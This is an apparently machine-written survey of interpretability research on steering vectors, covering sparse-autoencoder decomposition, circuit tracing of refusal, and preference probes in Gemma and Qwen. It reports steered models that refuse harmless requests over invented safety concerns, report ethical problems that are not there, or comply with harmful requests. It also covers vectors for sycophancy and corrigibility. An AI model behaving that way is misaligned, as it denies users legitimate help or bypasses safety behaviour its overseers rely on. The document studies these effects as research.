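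A fixed steering vector can change the output through a dormant direction alone, without a disconnected one. In the small network, adding (0, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1) produces 5 by changing only the dormant second number. The mean difference excludes this number because it never varies. In a real model, however, a nearly dormant direction may contribute a little to the mean difference, and a high steering strength can then push activations along that direction far beyond their usual range. A vector trained directly to change the output can include even a direction that never varies.

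### A vector that isn't unique and a concept that isn't there

Suppose the later layers of the clinic's assistant set the politeness of its replies from the sum of two activation coordinates, h₁ + h₂. Adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) to the activation raises the sum by 1, so these perpendicular vectors make the replies equally polite. Neither is the only politeness vector, but the model still has one politeness variable, the sum, which it computes as the dot product of the activation with (1, 1).

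A different assistant might have no such variable. One vector could raise the probability of "please" and another the probability of "thank you", and a judge might rate the replies as equally polite. The vectors would then produce the same behaviour without changing a shared variable.

Researchers can test whether different vectors work in the same way by steering with each one and recording how the activations change at a later layer, before the model chooses particular words. If the changes are similar, the vectors probably act through the same quantity inside the model. To call that quantity politeness, researchers would still need to show that it varies with politeness on ordinary prompts, and that holding it fixed makes the model's replies less sensitive to whether the situation calls for politeness.

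## Breaking a steering vector into features and circuits

If very different vectors can make a model behave in the same way, we can't infer what a particular vector contains from the model's behaviour. Researchers have therefore split the vector into directions that already have names, and traced which parts of the model carry its effect to the output.

### Decomposing a vector with a sparse autoencoder

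To split a vector, researchers mostly use a sparse autoencoder that someone has already trained on the model's ordinary activations. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. To decompose a steering vector v, the researcher encodes v as though it were an activation, lists the strongest features and reads their labels. The researcher then checks the list by decoding it and steering with the result. If the reconstructed vector no longer steers the model, the list is missing whatever made v effective.

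*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) summarises early attempts, which gave mixed results. In GPT-2 XL, some of the listed features seemed relevant to the behaviour and others didn't, and removing the irrelevant-looking ones sometimes improved steering. In another experiment, vectors for tasks such as translating English into Spanish worked much worse after reconstruction.

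### Why direct decomposition misleads

Mayne and colleagues took a mean-difference vector for corrigibility from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and decomposed it with an autoencoder of 16,384 features. They also decomposed the zero vector and got nearly the same list of features. Feature 4888 came first in both, with a strength of 95.0 for the corrigibility vector and 89.1 for the zero vector. Feature 15603 came second, with 36.3 and 35.9. The same two features ranked highest for all seven behaviours they tried.

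The encoder's bias, b_enc, explains this. For the zero vector, the list is just the positive part of the bias, and a difference vector is so much shorter than an activation that it barely changes the list. Lengthening the vector doesn't help. Ordinary activations contain large components that don't depend on the text, and the bias cancels them. Along feature 4888, for example, activations are strongly negative and the bias is about +86. Subtracting one activation from another removes these components, so nothing offsets the bias.

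A vector built from pairs should lower some features and raise others, but the encoder can't output negative strengths. Of the features active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% were more active on the negative side. A direct decomposition would leave out all of these, and it can also replace them with features unrelated to the pairs.

For example, in two dimensions with no bias, feature A could point along (1, 0) and feature B along (−0.82, 0.57), with a cosine of −0.82 between them. If the rejected responses activate A with a strength of 5, the chosen ones don't activate it, and neither set activates B, the difference vector is (−5, 0). Its dot product with A is −5, which the encoder turns into 0, and its dot product with B is 4.1. The decomposition therefore lists only B, although the responses differ only in A. The reconstructed vector, (−3.4, 2.3), points 35° away from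 the original. Mayne and colleagues found a pair of features with the same cosine in the corrigibility data, where a feature that rarely activated on any of the prompts appeared in the decomposition.

They suggest encoding the chosen and rejected activations separately and then subtracting one list from the other. In the example, this correctly gives −5 for A and 0 for B. The encoder then receives only ordinary activations, but the result contains the autoencoder's errors on both. A forum post, *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors*, reports that this method gave the same top two features for a refusal vector as a direct search for a few features that add up to it. This agreement is some evidence that the strongest features are right, but it doesn't cover the rest of the list.

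Even a correct list may not describe what the vector does when added to a new activation. Adding (−5, 0) to (8, 0), where A is already active, gives (3, 0), which lowers A and leaves B inactive. Adding it to (0, 0), where neither is active, gives (−5, 0), which activates B. Mayne and colleagues therefore doubt that a steering vector has one interpretation that holds in every context.

### The feature-recovery test

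Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, used decomposition to test whether steering vectors encode concepts. If they do, the autoencoder feature for a concept should be among the strongest features of that concept's vector more often than expected by chance. Shukla tested four ways of making steering vectors at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, using 950 concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and CryptoBench, which covers security. For every combination of method and layer, the matching feature was among the vector's top 20 for at most 0.4% of concepts.

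If the top 20 features were picked at random from an autoencoder's 16,384, they would include the right one for about one concept in 950. Four successes are too few to rule out chance after correcting for 20 tests, and none of Shukla's combinations was significant.

Vectors computed directly from activations seemed to line up with some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed the model's behaviour most, yet they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

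Mayne and colleagues' objection could explain much of the failed recovery. If a vector goes directly into the encoder, the bias causes the same features to rank highest whatever the vector contains. Shukla compares recovery with calibrated null baselines, which prevents those features from counting as a success but can't recover a concept feature that they have displaced. To check whether the test can succeed at all, a researcher could add a known feature's direction to half of a set of activations, compute the mean difference between the halves, and see whether the test finds the feature. If it didn't, the 0.4% would be very weak evidence about steering vectors.

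The objection doesn't explain why the trained vectors were nearly perpendicular to the features, since computing an angle doesn't require the encoder. But these vectors are trained only to change the output, and Gangloff's experiments showed that a direction can do that by affecting word choice while being a poor indicator of the concept. The angles are therefore evidence against treating a trained vector as the model's concept, and they are harder to dismiss than the recovery rate.

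The test also assumes that each concept is matched to the right feature. For *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took concepts from written descriptions of autoencoder features and had GPT-4o-mini write texts that included each concept. If a description is wrong, a vector built from those texts will follow the description, while the "matching" feature responds to something else. The Gemma model itself wrote the texts without the concept, so the mean difference between the two sets includes any difference in style between GPT-4o-mini and Gemma. If Shukla's vectors came from these texts, that difference in style could explain why formatting features dominated.

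*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) provides evidence that poor feature descriptions contributed to AxBench's finding that autoencoder features steered worse than simple alternatives. Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled features of a larger Gemma model using the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active on most posts with that tag and few others. The selected features steered almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as a prompt. Part of the gain must have other causes, because they also screened features for their effect on the output and tuned the steering strength for each one.

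### Are autoencoder features a fair standard?

Even with perfect labels, an autoencoder's features depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features for a block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between runs. They recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

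Whether a steering vector matches a feature can also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and Bussmann (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some captured information the smaller ones had missed. They also found that many features of a larger autoencoder break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. A small dictionary might have one feature for politeness, while a larger one might have separate features for thanking, apologising and formal address. A politeness vector could then match a feature in the small dictionary but none in the large one.

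Missing features can't explain the failures on AxBench, because the benchmark's concepts came from the features. Feature splitting could still explain them if several features share a concept and the test accepts only one.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that recur between runs carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features have little effect individually, but they reflect low-dimensional subspaces that do recur and that each run divides up differently. A fairer test of a steering vector would therefore measure how much of it lies in the space spanned by a group of related features, and repeat this with several autoencoders. Shukla's result is good evidence that steering vectors aren't copies of individual features, but much weaker evidence that they don't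 encode concepts.

### An autoencoder trained on differences

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) avoid the mismatch between activations and differences by training a small autoencoder on the differences. They match each token's activation from the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts, subtract, and train a dictionary of 16 directions, about four of which are active for a typical difference. They don't centre the data, so the differences keep the shift that the pairs share. They then steer with each direction, have a language model describe what changed, and keep the directions whose descriptions are relevant, accurate and distinct.

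In one experiment, the positive texts were answers to biomedical questions and the negative texts were answers to general instructions. At layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, four directions passed the filter, and they were described as cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatment, research findings, and disease. Steering with the ordinary mean difference produced a mixture of such topics that varied from prompt to prompt, while each of the four directions had a more consistent effect.

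Hiramatsu and colleagues also built an "unsafe" vector from responses with and without harmful content. At layer 13 of Qwen, its effects were unusually consistent, but only because it narrowly represented cyberattacks. A name based on the dataset would therefore be far too broad.

The decomposition depends on the method. When Hiramatsu and colleagues replaced the autoencoder with singular value decomposition (SVD), here equivalent to uncentred PCA, consistency was similar but the concepts differed. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, SVD yielded a single usable direction, for the word "online", while the autoencoder had yielded four, including one for hacking. The filter also accounts for some of the improvement, since randomly chosen individual difference vectors became more consistent after the same filtering. The results show that a mean difference can combine several effects that can be produced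 separately, but Hiramatsu and colleagues don't claim to have found the one correct decomposition.

### Denoised concept vectors

If a vector contains irrelevant features, reducing their share should improve it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, encode the positive and negative activations separately, as Mayne and colleagues recommend. They give each feature a score, the gap between its average strengths in the two groups divided by the sum of its variances. They then multiply the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, leave the others unchanged, decode, and add back the original reconstruction error. So the method amplifies the relevant features rather than deleting the rest. For a mean difference μ, the new vector is

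μ + (m − 1) Σ_j (ā_j⁺ − ā_j⁻) w_j

where the sum covers the selected features, ā_j⁺ and ā_j⁻ are the average strengths of feature j in the two groups, and w_j is its direction. With m = 10, the selected features count ten times as much as before.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate is the percentage of 50 prompts on which the model showed the desired behaviour with steering, minus the percentage without it.

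| Concept | Mean difference | Denoised mean difference | Linear probe | Denoised linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 | 6 | 20 |
| Short-sighted reward | 12 | 18 | 14 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 | 18 | 22 |
| Political speech | 20 | 36 | 12 | 22 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 2 | −2 | 8 |

Steering improved in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 6.7 points for the mean difference and 9 for the probe. But each prompt counts for two points, so the typical gain for the mean difference is three or four prompts. Zhao and colleagues also tried seven values of k and five of m, settings that the ordinary vectors don't have, so the denoised vectors had many more chances to score well. The largest k was 50,000, over a third of the dictionary, so it was not very selective. In a better control, they amplified features outside the top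 k. Success generally fell, but sometimes stayed about the same.

Denoising doesn't remove shared confounds such as length, because the score rewards any feature that distinguishes the two groups.

### Training a vector on preferences

One can also train a steering vector for its effect instead of computing it from differences between activations. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, were dissatisfied with vectors taken, like Im and Li's, from the answer letters of multiple-choice questions. In one example, about whether to keep a find of buried gold secret, they appended the letter for secrecy and added the wealth-seeking vector, but the model then recommended honesty. The activation at a letter the model didn't generate may not represent what the model is about to do.

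Their method freezes the model and learns only the vector v. For each preference pair, let Δ_chosen be the change in the log-probability of the chosen response when v is added at one layer, and Δ_rejected the same for the rejected response. Training minimises

−log σ(β(Δ_chosen − Δ_rejected))

where β is a constant. This has the form of the Bradley-Terry model, with changes in log-probability in place of reward scores. At the start v is zero, both changes are zero, and the loss is 0.69. If v came to raise the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lower the rejected one's by 1, the loss with β = 1 would fall to about 0.05. At random, Cao and colleagues also subtract v instead of adding it and reverse the goal, so that −v learns to favour the rejected response.

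Because a trained steering vector is optimised directly for control, successful steering with it is even weaker evidence about the model's own concepts than successful steering with a mean-difference vector.

### Tracing the effect through the model

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, asked whether vectors from different methods act through the same parts of a model. They studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, and in the first two they compared three vectors:

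- a mean difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests;
- a vector trained by next-token prediction, which raises the probability of responses that show the desired behaviour;
- a preference-optimised vector, trained on pairs of responses with a variant of the loss above. The variant compares the two responses' average log-probabilities per token under steering, and gives the preferred response more weight if the unsteered model finds it unlikely.

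The method treats the model as a network of connections between its attention and feed-forward blocks. Cheng and colleagues ran the same text with and without steering. For each connection, they estimated how far switching it from its unsteered to its steered value would move the next-token scores towards the steered response. They kept the connections with the largest estimated effects as a circuit, then tested it by steering the model while holding every other connection at its unsteered value. Circuits with 8 to 11% of the connections retained 85% of the mean-difference vector's effect, and the connections outside the circuit had almost no effect by themselves.

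The cosine similarities between the three vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits were nearly the same. When Cheng and colleagues compared two circuits, the larger contained about 90% or more of the smaller one's connections. A circuit found with one vector also preserved most of the other vectors' effect, while random circuits of twice the size preserved less than 10%.

The vectors were not fully independent, however. Some of the responses used to train the second and third vectors came from the model while the mean-difference vector was steering it, so training partly fitted them to reproduce that vector's effects. The comparison also included no vector for another behaviour at the same layer. If a formality vector used the same connections, the circuit would be a general route from that layer to the output rather than a mechanism for refusal.

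Cheng and colleagues then looked at how the mean-difference vector affects attention. An attention head computes a pattern of weights that determines how much information it takes from each earlier token, and it separately transforms that information. Freezing all the patterns at their unsteered values reduced steering performance by only 8.8% on average, while freezing the transformed information reduced it by 64%.

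The arithmetic of attention makes this plausible. Steering adds the same vector v to every token, and a head's attention weights sum to one. Apart from a rescaling step, the weighted average of the additions is therefore v whichever tokens the head attends to, so the head always adds the same transformed copy of v to its output. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found an extreme case near the end of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where adding a vector trained for reasoning left the attention pattern unchanged and was equivalent to adding a transformed copy of the vector just after the attention block.

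The 64% figure includes indirect effects that build up over the layers. Removing only v's direct effect on what the heads pass on reduced performance by 47%, and removing its direct effect on the feed-forward blocks reduced it by 45%. Attention is therefore only part of the mechanism, and Cheng and colleagues did not examine the feed-forward part in detail.

Cheng and colleagues could partly interpret the copies of v that heads pass on by finding which vocabulary words each copy most promotes. In Gemma, the next-token vector itself promoted fragments with no apparent connection to refusal, but its copy from one head promoted "prohibition" and "forbidding". The same head promoted similar words for all three vectors. These examples are only suggestive, because Cheng and colleagues chose the words they show from each head's top 20. Still, a vector that looks meaningless by itself may become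 meaningful once the model has processed it. This is another reason not to treat a failed decomposition at the steering layer as conclusive.

Tests on outputs alone couldn't have shown that three such different vectors act through the same connections. The result makes it more likely that the vectors are different inputs to one mechanism that produces refusal. But the circuits carry the difference between a steered and an unsteered run, so they describe what the model does with an added vector. To show that the model also uses this mechanism without steering, researchers would need to compare unsteered runs on a request it refuses and one it answers, and check whether the same connections carry the difference.

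## A direction fitted to the model's own choices

Most of the vectors discussed so far come from texts that someone else ranked and the model only read. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used the model's own choices instead. Their evidence that a single direction can encode a preference is probably the strongest so far. They let Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict from the activations how much the model favours each task.

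This method trains a supervised probe on the model's choices, without using difference vectors or PCA on human preference pairs. The labels record what the model picked, so there is no need to assume that it shares an annotator's taste. Because the probe is fitted to these labels, it can find a preference that PCA would miss because it contributes little variance. But a supervised probe will also pick up anything else that predicts its labels. Its success also doesn't show that the first principal component of a set of human preference pairs is a preference.

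### Evaluative and descriptive representations

Gemma tends to choose mathematics and fiction and avoid harmful requests. A probe that only detected mathematics problems would therefore predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues call such a representation descriptive because it concerns what the task is, while an evaluative representation concerns how much the model favours the task. Gilg's earlier research report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, compares the descriptive kind to a system that tracks whether an action leads to food. Its output would correlate closely with what a hungry animal wants, but would still describe the action.

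In the comments on *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg says an evaluative representation must both encode some value for the system and play a causal role in how the system selects actions.

One can test the first condition by keeping the task fixed and changing the preference. If a prompt tells Gemma that it hates cheese, a descriptive reading of a question about cheese should stay the same, while an evaluative reading should fall. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the test is imperfect because the prompt also changes descriptive facts about the context.

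### From choices to a probe

The researchers showed the model two tasks at a time and let it choose one to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from five collections: real requests to a chatbot, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set one value against another. They then fitted a score μ to each task, its utility, so that

P(model chooses A over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

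where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the Thurstonian model, which has the same form as Bradley-Terry with a slightly different curve. Equal utilities give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 1 gives 0.84. In the earlier report, which used about 15 comparisons per task, utilities from repeated runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones, so the choices are fairly stable.

Next, the researchers gave the model each task alone, as an ordinary request, and recorded the activation at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message. For Qwen, they used the last token before the reply. They fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, on 5,000 tasks and kept 1,000 for testing. The fitted weights are the direction, which they call the preference vector.

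On the held-out tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training and tested on it, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe with a correlation this high still gets many individual choices wrong. In the earlier report, a Gemma probe with a correlation of 0.86 predicted 77% of choices correctly, compared with about 87% for the fitted utilities themselves.

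As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on embeddings of the task texts from a separate model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. This baseline did worse for both models, and the gap widened on new topics. The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. The earlier report had used a very small embedding model, which reached only 0.35 on new topics, compared with 0.82 for the probe. After a reader objected, Gilg tried the larger one, which scored close to the 0.63 of a probe on the base version of Gemma. So about half of the original margin came from using a weak baseline.

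Another reader suggested that the probe might detect only what is "likely to appear in the answer". Gilg replied that the probe reads one task at a time, so it can't be reading which of two options the model is about to name. But it could still be reading how readily the model will comply with a request. If that mainly reflected refusals of harmful requests, the direction should change when those requests are left out. Refitting everything without the collection of harmful requests hardly changed it, giving a cosine of 0.96 with the original direction. Leaving out the simple instructions changed the direction most, lowering the cosine to 0.71.

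### Changing the preference but not the task

The earlier report tested prompts such as "You hate cheese" on eight subjects that were not in the probe's training data. For tasks about those subjects, the change in the probe's reading correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often Gemma chose the task. Two harder designs set the subject against the type of task, for example by giving a mathematics problem about cheese to a model prompted to love cheese and find mathematics tedious. The correlations were 0.86 and 0.88.

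In the most controlled version, the researchers wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed in only one sentence. One biography ends by expressing a fascination with TED talks on AI, and its counterpart ends by calling them painfully dull. In comparisons between paired biographies, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. Both sentences name the subject, so word overlap can't explain the result. A representation of "a subject described favorably in the prompt" could explain it, and it isn't obvious whether such a representation counts as descriptive.

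Gilg and colleagues paired harmful requests with harmless rewrites and took the probe's reading at the end of a reply they had written into the assistant's turn. Without a persona, Gemma's readings were much lower for the harmful requests, with a gap of −4.52. The gap became +1.15 when the prompt gave Gemma the persona of Damien Kross, an evil man who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive tasks. The text-embedding probe's gap stayed negative on the same prompts. A detector of harmful content should not reverse when the content stays the same, so this is good evidence that the reading depends on what the current character favours.

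The gap reversed cleanly only in Gemma and only at the end of the assistant's turn, although the probe was trained at the end of the user's turn. At the end of the user's turn in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign. The text-embedding probe also separated harmful from harmless requests better than the preference vector did at the end of the user's turn. The persona tests are good evidence of robust decoding, though the evil persona was the hardest and least consistent case.

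### Steering the choice

To test whether the vector could control Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues gave the model two tasks, adding the vector to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracting it on the other's. As the strength, measured as a fraction of the typical length of an activation, went from −0.06 to 0.06, the probability that Gemma chose the task whose activations had the vector added rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction had no effect.

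Steering only one of the two tasks had a weaker effect, moving the probability by about 0.50 in total. When both tasks were harmless, nearly all of this shift came from subtracting the vector, which made Gemma less likely to choose the steered task. Adding the vector to one harmless task didn't make Gemma choose it more than about half the time.

The researchers chose layer 23 using 50 pairs and then tested it on 150 others, of which two were repeats and 38 shared at least one task with the first set. They set the largest strength at 0.06 after seeing the results for the 150 pairs, so they call the range exploratory. This late choice probably matters little, because the total swing of 0.94 they report for Gemma in another comparison was apparently measured at a strength of 0.05, which they had planned from the start.

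The choice of layer matters much more. The probe reads utilities best between layers 26 and 35, while steering works between layers 17 and 26 and peaks at 23. In the earlier report, Gilg took the vector from layer 31, near the best layer for reading, and it shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even on pairs where Gemma had no clear preference.

One explanation is that the model evaluates each task on the task's own tokens and then gathers the result at the end-of-turn token, where the probe reads it, so steering would have to act before then. An activation-patching experiment supports this. The researchers ran each pair of tasks in both orders and replaced the end-of-turn activation in one run with that from the other. Patching all layers at once reversed the model's choice in 57% of cases. Patching a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24, reversed more than half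 of the choices between layers 28 and 34, and stopped working at layer 35.

Because the layers differ, the vector that steers is also different from the vector that reads best. The researchers steered each layer with a probe trained at that layer. Probes from about layer 26 onwards point in similar directions. Probes from early layers are nearly perpendicular to these late ones, and layer 23 lies between the two groups. Gilg and colleagues describe a single axis shared by their main experiments. The cosine between the probes from layers 23 and 32 would show how far that is true.

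Steering failed on Qwen-3.5-122B, although the probe predicted utilities even better than on Gemma. The swing never exceeded 0.06 across six layers, and raising the strength as far as 2.0 increased it to only 0.17. This was a pilot with ten pairs. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and Gilg and colleagues cite evidence that steering with a single direction works less well on such models. Still, the second condition for an evaluative representation has support only in Gemma.

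### Other personas

Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities for the default assistant and six personas: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, Kross, and Aura, who believes that it has inner experiences. They then tested each persona's probe on every other persona, where it should predict little if each persona had its own preference direction. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the new persona's utilities better than did the assumption that the two personas had the same tastes. The average correlation was about 0.44.

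For personas with opposite tastes, this is a weak standard, because a probe that predicted nothing would also meet it. In the earlier report, applying the default assistant's probe to Kross gave a correlation of −0.16. The probes also retain the tastes of the persona they were trained on. Across persona pairs that exclude the default assistant, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of its training persona and at only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. So a probe trained on the mathematician and applied to the slacker would typically give readings closer to the mathematician's tastes than to the slacker's.

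The default assistant's vector worked better for steering other personas than for reading their preferences. Using it to steer the two tasks in opposite directions gave almost complete control over every persona's choices, and even Kross could be steered to help someone.

Transfer was much weaker when the persona came from training rather than a prompt. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to have a sadistic persona. The default probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of 0.05 with the default utilities, although each probe worked well on its own model. Transfer was better for eleven milder characters trained into Llama-3.1-8B, but the researchers picked the best layer for each character separately. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, on the ICML conference's site, describes the representation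 as "largely shared across personas", while the October 2026 version says only that some preference information transfers.

### Whether Gemma relies on the direction

The evidence that Gemma uses the direction is much weaker than the evidence that the direction can control its choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from every token's activation, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98 to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23. Removing a random direction changed more choices, with agreement between 75 and 96%.

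They suggest that the choice depends on many directions, so Gemma doesn't need this one. They also consider a weaker explanation, that removing any single direction out of 5,376 is too small a change to matter. But that doesn't fit the result of their own control, in which removing one random direction changed up to a quarter of the choices. That result is also puzzling, because removing a random direction should change very little.

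A difference in variance could explain part of this. Like the linear classifiers discussed earlier, ridge regression tends to find low-variance directions, so removing one may remove little of the variation in the activations, and the researchers didn't match the random directions for variance. The patching experiment shows that the choice is stored at the end-of-turn token by about layer 28. It doesn't show that the model stores the choice along the preference vector, because it replaces the whole activation at that token.

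The direction isn't unique, and Gilg and colleagues don't claim it is. When they removed one direction after another, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, each new probe predicted utilities for familiar topics about as well as the first, but accuracy on new topics fell sharply after the first removal. This favours the original direction, since the later ones seem to rely on facts about particular topics. But the second direction tracked preferences under new personas almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58.

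Steering also affects behaviour other than the choice between tasks. Adding the vector to all tokens at a strength of 0.05 raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and subtracting it made Gemma refuse harmless requests over invented safety concerns. Subtracting it from the tokens of a passage in a long document made Gemma report ethical problems that weren't there. A change in how favourably the model evaluates what it reads could explain all of these effects, in which case "preference between tasks" is too narrow a description of the vector.

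### Truth, approval or fit with the character

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe only on tasks, but it also separates true statements from false ones. They tested it on about 500 of each, all of which both models judge correctly. At the end of the user's turn, the probe's readings in Gemma were 1.9 standard deviations higher for true statements than for false ones. The vector might therefore track truth, or a general approval that covers both true statements and tasks the model prefers.

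The direction is unlikely to represent only truth, because a prompt describing a compulsive liar changed the gap from +1.9 to −1.84 for the same statements. General approval is harder to rule out. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) applied PCA to the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while it supported or opposed 175 value statements. They had balanced the set between support and opposition, so the verdict varied a great deal, and the first component correlated with it at 0.89. Readings along this component correlated at 0.995 with readings along a direction for the truth of simple statements about the alphabet. Steering with the component also changed how the model judged the tone of news headlines.

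Lu and colleagues conclude that the model represents "good" and "true" on one axis. The axis could be little more than a readiness to agree, but it also affected choices between words such as "positive" and "negative", though not between "apple" and "banana". Comparing this axis with a preference vector from the same model would show how much of the preference vector is approval. *Value Entanglement* (2026) adds that moral content influences some models' grammar ratings, and that the pleasantness of the sentences doesn't explain this effect. Models may therefore separate different kinds of "good" less than people do.

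The vector might also track whether something fits the character the model is playing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found directions for factuality and ethics in the same Gemma model. Both reversed after a prompt announced "opposite day" and gave a few examples of reversed answers. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such directions may reflect the behaviour the model treats as correct at that moment, usually being truthful and ethical. This explanation would fit the reversals under Kross and the liar equally well.

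Gilg and colleagues also argue against a related objection, that the vector only makes the model follow its persona prompt more closely. A positive push makes Kross choose the task that receives it, even when that task is helpful, whereas following the persona more closely should make him choose the harmful task whichever one they steer. Steering still controlled the choice when they moved the persona prompt to an earlier message, although the effect was slightly weaker. At high strengths, the vector can also make the default assistant turn down tasks as beneath it, which does not look like obedience. They add that these results do not rule out every explanation based on instructions or on how much a task stands out in the context.

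These replies work against the compliance explanation, but less well against the fit explanation, in which the direction means "this is the kind of thing my character does". Adding that direction to a helpful task would mark the task as suitable for Kross, and he would choose it, as he did in the experiment. To distinguish fit from preference, the researchers would need a character whose role and wishes differ, such as an accountant who always accepts audits but would rather paint. They would also need a separate measure of what he would rather do, because the fitted utilities reflect only what he chooses.

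The steering result isn't trivial, since not every value direction changes which option a model picks. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. Adding it made the model backtrack less on mathematics problems, but raising it on one of the options in a user's message did not make the model pick that option more often. They take this to mean that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing rather than how desirable an option is. The comparison is limited because Gilg and colleagues' own vector didn't steer a Qwen model either.

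### Preference and feeling

Gilg and colleagues define an evaluative representation in terms of information and its effect on choice, so it need not involve any feeling. They are interested in these representations partly because some theories hold that they are necessary, but not sufficient, for experiences that feel good or bad. Carruthers (2018), for example, argues in *Valence and Value* that the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience is a nonconceptual representation of value. Gilg and colleagues say that their experiments don't test consciousness or welfare. Their co-author Patrick Butlin likewise notes in his slides, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, that not every apparently evaluative representation in an AI system is a candidate for an experience that feels good or bad.

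Choices between tasks may not show motivation in the ordinary sense. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* argues that people show what they value by working harder for it, which a model has no chance to do when choosing between two options. The evidence on effort is mixed. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) reports that models' preferences reliably predict the advice they give. But on a question-answering test, only two of five models were slightly more accurate when the result favoured something they preferred, and one was less accurate. Preferences made no detectable difference on complex tasks for agents.

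*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) came closer to the question of feeling by building a vector from passages about emotional states such as contentment and distress. Each model wrote about two meaningless "zones", and the researchers added the vector only while the model reprocessed its finished text about one of them. They then turned steering off and had the model choose a zone with the same text still in context. Five of seven models tended to choose the zone they had processed with the positive vector. Gemma-3-27B was one of the two without a robust effect, but Berg and Kaiser steered it at layer 31, outside the range of layers where Gilg and colleagues could control its choices.

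Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies the effect. They also had the models predict the choice of a third person who had never visited either zone, and the vector shifted these predictions just as much. The models seem to have treated the added valence as a fact about the place that would matter to anyone choosing, rather than as a record of how their own visit had felt.
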